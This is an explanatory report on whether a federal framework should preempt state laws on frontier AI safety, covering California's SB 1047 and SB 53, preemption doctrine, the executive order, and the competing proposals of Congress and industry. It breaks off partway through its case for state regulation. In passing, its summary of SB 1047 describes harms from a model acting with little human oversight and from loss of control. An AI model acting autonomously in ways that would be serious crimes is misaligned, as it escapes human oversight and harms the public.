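# Regulating Frontier AI in the United States: Can a Federal Framework Replace State Laws?

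## How the dispute began, and who has the power to regulate

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and sell access to them throughout the United States. As of 6 December 2026, no federal statute on the safety of these models is in force. California has its own law, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Since 2024, lawmakers have argued over whether the states, Congress or both should set the rules, and whether a federal law should override existing state laws.

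The dispute began with California's Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a 2024 bill, covered an AI model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training uses these calculations to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Legislators use the total number of operations as a rough proxy for how capable the model is likely to be.

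The bill targeted what it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included losses on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if its actions would be serious crimes for a person. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

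Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, have the means to shut it down promptly, and write, publish and follow a safety protocol, a forerunner of the safety frameworks in later statutes. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, to the state attorney general. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

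The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of this as a duty to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes the protocol, but the bill also forbade developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million, then $30 million. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

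In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave reasons for his decision that are in some tension. He objected that a test based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous, and so would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of where and how people used a system, so a large model performing basic functions would face the same stringent standards as one making critical decisions. The first objection is a reason to cover more models, and the second is a reason to cover fewer. Both favour regulating by risk rather than size, but Newsom offered no measure of risk to replace computing power.

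The bill partly met his further demand that the rules adapt as the technology changes. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing threshold every year. But the $100 million cost test would have stayed, so the bill would still not have covered a cheap but dangerous model.

Newsom did not question California's right to act, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it was based on evidence and science. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics on a replacement. Axios reported that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would be among the experts.

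Wiener replied, in a statement carried by Courthouse News Service, that the companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable". Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, which drew on the experts' report and relied mainly on disclosure. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, he again pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework.

### Why a few developers raise a national question

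Most of the laws and bills that followed SB 1047 kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than that amount of computing, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or begun to. They put heavier duties on "large" developers, identified by revenue or spending. Few companies can pay for training on this scale, and many of them are in California, which had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies according to Newsom's veto message.

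That concentration gives one state unusual reach, because a developer trains a model once and serves it to customers in every state. If California requires a certain test before release, users in Ohio receive a model that has passed it, whether or not Ohio's legislature wanted the test. A state's inspections of its restaurants or hospitals don't affect other states in this way. SB 1047 defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model, without mentioning where the training took place. New York or Illinois can claim the same authority over the same few companies, because the companies have customers there too.

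How far state laws force developers to offer a single national product depends on the rule. The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that online services can now tell where a user is and adjust what they offer state by state, as they already do for privacy law. The argument holds for age checks and for notices that the customer is talking to a machine. It is much weaker for rules about training, since a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state. It can meet every state's requirements at once, or withhold the model from states whose requirements it dislikes. A duty to publish a document falls somewhere in between, because one document may satisfy every state if they all require the same contents.

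### How federal law displaces state law

American states can regulate without the federal government's permission. Each has the "police power", a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Congress has no such general authority and must rely on a power listed in the Constitution. For AI, the obvious candidate is the power to regulate commerce among the states. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, states often act first on a new technology, and Congress sometimes standardises the rules later. Consumer protection, environmental regulation and financial oversight all developed in that order.

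Once Congress legislates, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes the forms it takes.

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. The scope of the ban depends heavily on its wording, because the Supreme Court has given particular meanings to stock phrases such as "related to", "covering" and "in addition to, or different than", and has carried those meanings from one statute to another. A federal bill that preempted state laws "related to" frontier models could therefore displace considerably more state law than one that preempted state laws "covering" catastrophic risk.

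Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave no room for state regulation. Nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals are established examples.

Conflict preemption also arises by implication. It applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Court has found it impossible to obey both rules even where the company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market. A state rule may be an obstruction merely because it is stricter than the federal one, if Congress intended the federal standard to be the strictest allowed.

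These forms can overlap. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety scheme blocked certain lawsuits under state law even though the statute's own preemption clause did not reach them. Courts may therefore find that an AI bill cancels more state laws than its text expressly does. The states have some protection from a presumption that Congress does not mean to displace their police powers unless it makes that purpose clear, but this protection is weak. Adkins and colleagues show that the Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and that since a 2016 decision the federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it still governs express preemption clauses.

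Congress can settle much of this in advance by deciding whether its standard is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. To set a floor, drafters usually add a savings clause, a provision that preserves some category of state law. The effect of such a clause depends heavily on its exact wording, according to a guide to preemption from Duke University (2022).

SB 1047 included a sentence stating that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. The sentence added little, since the Supremacy Clause would have produced the same result. Without a federal statute on frontier safety, there is also no express preemption clause, no federal scheme that occupies the field, and very little federal law for a state law to conflict with.

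### The limit on burdens to interstate commerce

The Supreme Court has long read the Commerce Clause as implicitly prohibiting some state laws, even on subjects where Congress has never legislated. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. Its core rule is that a state may not favour its own businesses by burdening competitors elsewhere. The doctrine is harder to apply to laws that treat everyone alike but impose most of their costs on people in other states, as critics say state AI laws do.

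The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's Proposition 12. That law bans the sale of pork from animals whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states bear most of the cost. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against outsiders, and argued instead for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. The Court rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders, and that the precedents the farm groups cited were about protectionism.

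The farm groups also relied on a 1970 decision, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, which lets a court strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. They lost on this argument too, but the justices disagreed about why. Gorsuch and two colleagues thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could, but saw no substantial burden in the complaint. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the two who had joined Gorsuch on the weighing, did see a substantial burden. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others would have let the claim proceed. Six of the nine justices therefore left the balancing test in place, and five thought the farm groups had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but the claim failed because only four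 held both views.

That leaves critics of state AI laws some legal support. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the three justices who joined Roberts, also wrote separately. Amy Howe, who reports on the Supreme Court, quotes his concern that California was trying to "unilaterally impose its moral and policy preferences" on the country. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, similarly argues that recent state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their local benefits.

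In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed against the main frontier safety laws. *Pike* concerned an Arizona order requiring growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state, and the Court distinguished that order from safety legislation. Whether a safety law will bring real benefits is a policy judgement, and after *Ross* a judge is unlikely to overrule a legislature on it. Bullock does expect courts to strike down a law that burdens out-of-state developers but exempts local ones.

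Even lawyers working for industry describe the law as uncertain. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a law firm's memo for a trade group, acknowledges that out-of-state effects alone are not enough to void a law. It places laws that tie prices inside a state to prices outside it at the other extreme, and finds few clear rules in between. Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* (July 2026) proposes a different constitutional theory, under which courts would ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. The search for a new theory is some evidence of how much *Ross* weakened the old one. Under current doctrine, Bullock has the better view, which is that an evenhanded state law on frontier safety will probably survive and that its opponents will need Congress to override it.

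### Why an executive order is not enough

President Trump tried another approach on 11 December 2025, issuing an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Bullock writes that the order "does not, and could not" preempt any of them. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, not a statute, and the Supremacy Clause gives it no power to displace a state statute.

Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given them. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) notes that the commission's express power to override states concerns telecommunications services, and that the order did not explain how that power could extend to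 AI.

The president can also have the Justice Department challenge state laws in court. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the department set up a task force to do this on 9 January 2026. Its lawyers must still persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal law, so *Ross* and the lack of a federal statute remain obstacles. Ropes & Gray advises that companies must keep complying with a state law until a court strikes it down.

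### Three proposals that share a name

People who call for a "federal framework" or a "national standard" may want different things. For example, if a state gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, Congress could respond in several ways.

Congress could set a deadline of 15 days and forbid states from requiring faster reporting. This is a federal ceiling, a standard that replaces state law. The state's 72-hour deadline would no longer apply, and every developer in the country would have 15 days. Congress could instead set the 15 days as a floor. Every developer would then have to report within 15 days, and those subject to the state's law would still have to meet its 72-hour deadline. Or Congress could set no deadline and prohibit states from regulating AI for some years. Under this moratorium, no law would require developers to report at all.

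In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A bill can also combine a moratorium with federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The effect of such a bill depends on what the federal rules require, which state rules they cancel, and what happens after the three years end.

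Bullock observes that federal AI policy is considerably more popular than stopping states from making their own, and that advocates of preemption now use "federal framework" as a euphemism for preemption. He cites the title of the December 2025 order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", as an example.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
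| June 2025 | The experts whom Newsom convened publish their report on frontier AI |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | President Trump calls for one federal standard |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves a moratorium out of the annual defense bill |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws |
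| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 9 January 2026 | The Justice Department creates its AI Litigation Task Force |
| 11 March 2026 | The executive order's deadline for other agencies passes unmet |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft bill |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| 6 December 2026 | No federal statute on frontier AI safety is in force; the New York and Illinois laws are weeks from taking effect |

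## The case for one national law

Supporters of a single national law agree that Congress, not the states, should decide what developers of frontier models must do, but they disagree about how much to require. Representative Obernolte and his allies want to impose safety duties on the largest developers and stop states from adding to them. The White House, several think tanks and much of the technology industry want a uniform standard with light requirements. The two camps use many of the same arguments.

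### Models cross state lines

Obernolte and Trahan make the basic argument in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed that accompanied their draft bill. They argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state, people use them in all fifty, and the risks cross state lines, so protections that "depend on your zip code" are not enough. The argument understates the reach of state laws, since a test that California requires before release also benefits users in Ohio. But Ohio cannot enforce California's law and has no say if California weakens or repeals it.

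The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a different conclusion from the same fact. It regards AI as almost always a matter of interstate commerce, and so "an inherently federal issue", and fears that state rules will end the light regulation under which the American internet industry grew. Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, adds an economic reason in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He told a House subcommittee that AI systems become more valuable as more people use them, and that separate state rules can limit that value by obstructing access to data and users.

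Congress has good reason to legislate because AI models are used across state lines. A federal minimum would protect people in every state while letting states add stricter rules, so the case for a federal ceiling depends on the harm those additional rules would do.

### One large state and the other 49

Thierer mainly objects to California and New York dictating AI policy for the whole country. When he testified in September 2025, California had almost 50 AI-related measures pending and New York had more than 130. Defenders of state regulation often call the states laboratories because each can try its own rules and learn from the others' results. Thierer replies that this fails when companies have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, because a state that prefers lighter rules never gets to try them. In that case, Texans also end up living under rules made by California legislators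 they cannot vote out.

Thierer also warns of a cacophony of conflicting state rules. This is a different complaint from the objection that one state dictates to the rest. If every developer follows California, the country already has a single standard, and the objection is to who wrote it and how strict it is. Each complaint can be true of a different subject. The strictest rule about training a model tends to govern nationally, while rules about using AI to hire people can vary from state to state. For frontier safety, the objection to one state's reach is therefore stronger.

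Some Democrats have also worried about a patchwork of state laws. Thierer quotes Governors Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who had all criticised state-by-state regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act three months later. Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), although the trade group had asked him for a veto. Both governors evidently preferred state laws to waiting for Congress.

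### Washington has the secrets and the specialists

The frontier safety laws deal mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard and what information would make them easy. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Thierer argues that state officials lack both the technical expertise and the classified intelligence to do this work. He would give it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, with more money and authority if it needs them.

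OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists further federal advantages: specialists in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, secure computers for running the tests, and established ways of working with allies. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, objects to states in effect making national-security decisions for the whole country. The models that could help attackers could also help the people who defend power grids and government networks, and he wants those defenders to have them quickly. On this view, a state that delayed a release to protect its own residents might leave the country less safe.

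This is a strong argument against fifty state testing programmes or a state licence for frontier models, but a much weaker one against a duty to disclose. California doesn't need classified information to require a company to publish its safety framework or report the theft of its model weights. Lehane himself draws roughly the same line. He supports state laws that require a published framework, incident reports and independent audits, but would leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

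### The cost to smaller firms

Lawyers' fees burden small companies more than large ones because small companies have fewer customers to spread them over. O'Bagy, writing for the industry group TechNet, says that more than 1,000 state AI bills are burdening small business and holding back investment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, though the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

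The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier safety. Legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a CCIA count reported by Broadband Breakfast. State AI laws include rules for models, rules on hiring and studies of the technology's effects, according to the Cato Institute. Few start-ups could afford enough computing to be covered by the frontier laws.

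Supporters of a national law make the same point when defending their own proposals. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says the FRONTIER Act would regulate only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, not start-ups. But if a threshold is enough to protect start-ups from a federal law, the similar one in California's law protects them too.

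The argument is stronger for the many state bills on everyday uses of AI. Thierer points out that these bills differ in how they define "high risk" AI and a "consequential decision", and in how they assign duties to developers, deployers, distributors and integrators. A small company selling recruitment software in twenty states would have to work out which of these roles it had in each state. That is a good reason for common definitions, but it does not settle what Congress should do about frontier models.

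### Bargaining abroad

One international reason supporters give for uniformity is competition. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warns against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". How much the frontier laws would slow American developers depends on what the laws require, and a duty to publish documents is unlikely to slow them much.

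There is also a diplomatic reason for a national law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an international forum, led by the United States, to set accepted standards for AI. Lehane argues that federal legislation would give such an effort a strong foundation. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes how this might work. An American body would verify that a developer had met its safety standards, and other governments would agree to accept the result, so the developer would not need to go through a separate process in each country.

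A foreign government could make that agreement far more easily with Washington than with California, New York and Illinois separately, and the Constitution forbids states to make treaties. The agreement would require a federal standard, but it would not strictly require ending state standards. Washington could offer its certificate abroad while California set stricter requirements at home. But a foreign government might reasonably object to accepting a certificate that California considered insufficient.

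### Is it deregulation under another name?

Critics suspect that supporters of a national standard really want no standard. Common Dreams quotes Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, who called the White House's proposal "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". One way to test this suspicion is to compare the duties each proposal would create with those it would cancel. The results differ a good deal from one supporter's proposal to another's.

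### What the White House asks of Congress

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, is a list of recommendations with no legal force. Much of it concerns subjects other than frontier safety. The White House asks Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm on AI services that minors are likely to use. It wants to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres and to speed up federal permits for building them. It also asks Congress to let the courts decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, and to stop federal officials from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons.

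On state law, the White House wants Congress to preempt AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It would impose three specific limits:

- States could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and closely tied to foreign policy and national security.
- States could not unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. A landlord may lawfully choose between tenants by hand, for example, so a state might not be able to place heavy extra requirements on a landlord who used software to do it.
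- States could not penalise developers when a third party used their models to break the law.

States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over where companies build data centres and over their own agencies' use of AI.

The limit on regulating development would probably remove the core of the frontier safety laws, which govern how a company assesses a model and protects its weights. The limit on penalties matters too, because apart from loss of control, the disasters these laws address are mostly crimes that someone else would commit with the model.

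The White House proposes very little to replace the state rules. It asks Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It does not ask for mandatory testing, published safety frameworks, incident reports or audits. It opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and prefers existing regulators and industry-led standards. Without a federal statute on frontier safety, those regulators would have little to enforce.

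The administration has since added some voluntary measures. In June, according to Obernolte and Trahan's op-ed, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. In October, the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment in many respects as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves some questions about frontier governance unanswered.

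The charge of deregulation is therefore fair on frontier safety. If Congress enacted the March recommendations as written, it would cancel binding state duties without creating binding federal ones. The charge does not apply to the framework's provisions on children, which would place new requirements on companies.

### The light-touch think tanks and trade groups

The think tanks that favour light regulation do not all want the same thing. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses the March recommendations, including the opposition to a new rulemaking body. Six months earlier, Thierer, a fellow at the institute, had gone somewhat further by suggesting that Congress might adopt new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules for AI safety. He treated preemption as necessary but these federal duties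 as optional, and he was also willing to see Congress try again for a moratorium.

Cato's position is similar. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for frontier AI, Londono (2026) argues that a federal statute would have to be "unifying" and "preemptive" to help consumers and industry. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) wrote in November that members of the new Congress had shown an appetite for heavy-handed regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He saw this as a chance to pass a light law that addressed the main concerns.

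TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, is harder to classify. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argues that only Congress has the authority to preempt state laws broadly and that it will have to compromise to do so. He describes the limits on preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft as concessions, and he does not object to the duties in the draft.

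Trade groups have been more enthusiastic about preemption than about duties. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised the White House framework the day it appeared, and added that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge. In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them.

### One standard with real duties

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Franklin and Trahan among the five original cosponsors. It would require developers to publish information about their models and their handling of catastrophic risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Obernolte says this would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". In the June draft, he and Trahan proposed to end the states' power to write the rules but let state attorneys general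 receive the reports and take enforcement action.

This exchange would create duties in the many states that have no frontier law, so calling it deregulation is inaccurate. Even some people who worry a lot about catastrophic risk find it reasonable in principle. When OpenAI proposed a similar exchange in June, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good.

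Critics' better objection is that a ceiling prevents states from responding when the federal rules turn out to be too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that the June draft would "freeze" state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. That claim seems too broad. As Jung describes the draft, it would have preempted only state rules aimed at the development of AI models, for three years, and left alone general laws and rules about how people use AI. But "freeze" is a fair description of what it would have done to state rules on developing frontier models.

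Trahan has since moved away from uniformity. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. By 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, the full text had not appeared. If the text matches the summary, Obernolte's bill will keep the duties it imposes but will no longer set the single standard he has argued for.

### What the companies say now

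Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI has since changed its position the most. In 2025 it asked for federal preemption. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* supported the request, citing SB 1047 as an example of what California might otherwise impose on the country. By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing that Congress adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add to them, and only then preempt state laws on the same risks.

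The most important addition is a compulsory test. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal government would learn more about new models than any state law requires, but developers would still decide whether to release them.

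Lehane calls the route to such a law "reverse federalism". States pass matching laws, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually writes that standard into federal law. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national requirements and endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI models' capabilities.

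OpenAI may also have had a tactical reason for supporting state laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the state campaign as a backup plan, adopted when the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that the company had already influenced the California and New York laws. But OpenAI also supported the Illinois law, which requires outside audits that neither of the other two states had required. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised.

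Google now says that it has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, but it still thinks the federal government should ultimately take the lead on national security. It proposes a new body, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Before releasing a significantly new model, developers would attest to this body that they had followed their own published safety framework. Auditors would check their compliance once a year and report in confidence. The body's board would include both industry representatives and independent directors. Developers would still be regulated under this plan, but much of the regulation would be self-regulation, at least until the new body develops its own standards. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a comparison of five developers by Pielemeier,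 Kakkar and colleagues (2026), Google has not explicitly asked Congress to override the states.

Meta's position shows less sign of change. Pielemeier and colleagues report that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects government review before release and thinks that even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and help from Meta's engineers during training. He does not mention outside audits. The comparison uses a 2023 Microsoft proposal to license powerful models and the data centres that train them, so it gives no evidence that Microsoft's position has changed since 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork of state laws. Anthropic, the fifth company, opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

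The venture capital firm a16z has moved from its 2025 legal argument about interstate commerce to election spending. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are backing super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups are spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules.

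Brockman's money and Lehane's endorsements of state bills appear to work against each other. Stan thinks they fit together if the aim is to help write the rules, whoever enacts them. They are also consistent with OpenAI's June proposal, which treats state laws as a step towards a federal law that replaces them. The important question is whether OpenAI would accept a federal law that overrides state laws without imposing duties of its own. Lehane has said that OpenAI expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". A law that replaced state requirements with voluntary commitments alone would not meet that description.

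## The case for states acting first

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. He wants Congress to act on AI within its first 100 days and to create "a real regulator" (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He also opposes broad preemption of state laws (Newsroom America, 2026, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*). Most defenders of state AI laws similarly want federal rules, and want states to keep legislating at least until those rules exist.

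Supporters of states acting first include Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and attorneys general and state legislators from both parties. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also support this approach.

### A promised law protects nobody

In February 2026 Wiener pointed out that Congress had failed to pass laws on privacy, net neutrality or children's use of social media. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI while forbidding the states to act. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a Center for American Progress report, attributes many state lawmakers' quick action on AI to Congress's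 failure to pass a privacy law. Alvarez also notes that large language models did not exist ten years earlier, so a ten-year ban on state laws could span several changes that large.

In an interview carried by WUSF's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025), Bores agreed that fifty state standards with no federal one could in theory hamper developers. But at the time the country had one transparency law, in California, and one stricter bill pending in New York. He said Congress could pass a national standard if it feared a patchwork of state laws.

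He also said his bill was not onerous, since it largely required what the companies had already promised. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports his complaint that developers had not kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and had released models without publishing safety documents. Such a law adds little burden for a company that keeps its promises. For the same reason, it mainly prevents backsliding and adds less protection against risks that the companies never promised to address.

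The argument from delay is decisive against a moratorium with no federal rules, but much weaker against a federal law whose duties begin the day it displaces state ones. Some opponents of preemption blur this difference. In June 2026, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter to Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), against the three-year preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. They wrote that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. That was wrong about frontier safety, because the draft would have required certain developers to address risks before releasing a model. The complaint is fairer for the other state measures listed in the letter, such as rules on training models with copyrighted work, because a duty to manage catastrophic risk would not replace them.

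### States have moved faster

In July 2025 Wiener proposed adding transparency duties for frontier developers to SB 53, his existing bill. Newsom signed it less than three months later. New York enacted its law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Republicans joined Democrats in passing the Illinois bill almost unanimously, according to Fortune (2026).

Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who has sponsored AI bills, thinks states notice problems first and can change course quickly. She told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because "it just takes too long" (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

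Being able to amend a law may matter more than being able to pass one. Wiener says AI is not "frozen in amber", and he doesn't consider SB 53 finished. Federal technology law can go unrevised for decades. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general complains that social media companies now invoke it against claims about harm to children, although Congress passed it at a very different time and for other purposes. A mistake in a federal AI law could last as long, and if that law barred states from setting stricter rules, no state could correct it.

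States act faster than Congress, but they are still slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect a year and a half later. Many state legislators also have other full-time jobs. In *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026), an Associated Press report, Vermont representative Monique Priestley says that about a third of the state's 482 registered lobbyists got involved when she proposed a data privacy law, which the governor vetoed. Priestley, a Democrat who has worked in technology, co-chairs a national task force of younger state lawmakers with Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee. Its members share ideas for bills and advice on handling lobbyists. This helps with drafting, but it doesn't give part-time legislators more time to respond to lobbyists.

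### Several experiments at once

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that "parallel beats serial." Nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI, so several legislatures trying different rules at once should find a good one sooner than a single regulator trying one rule after another.

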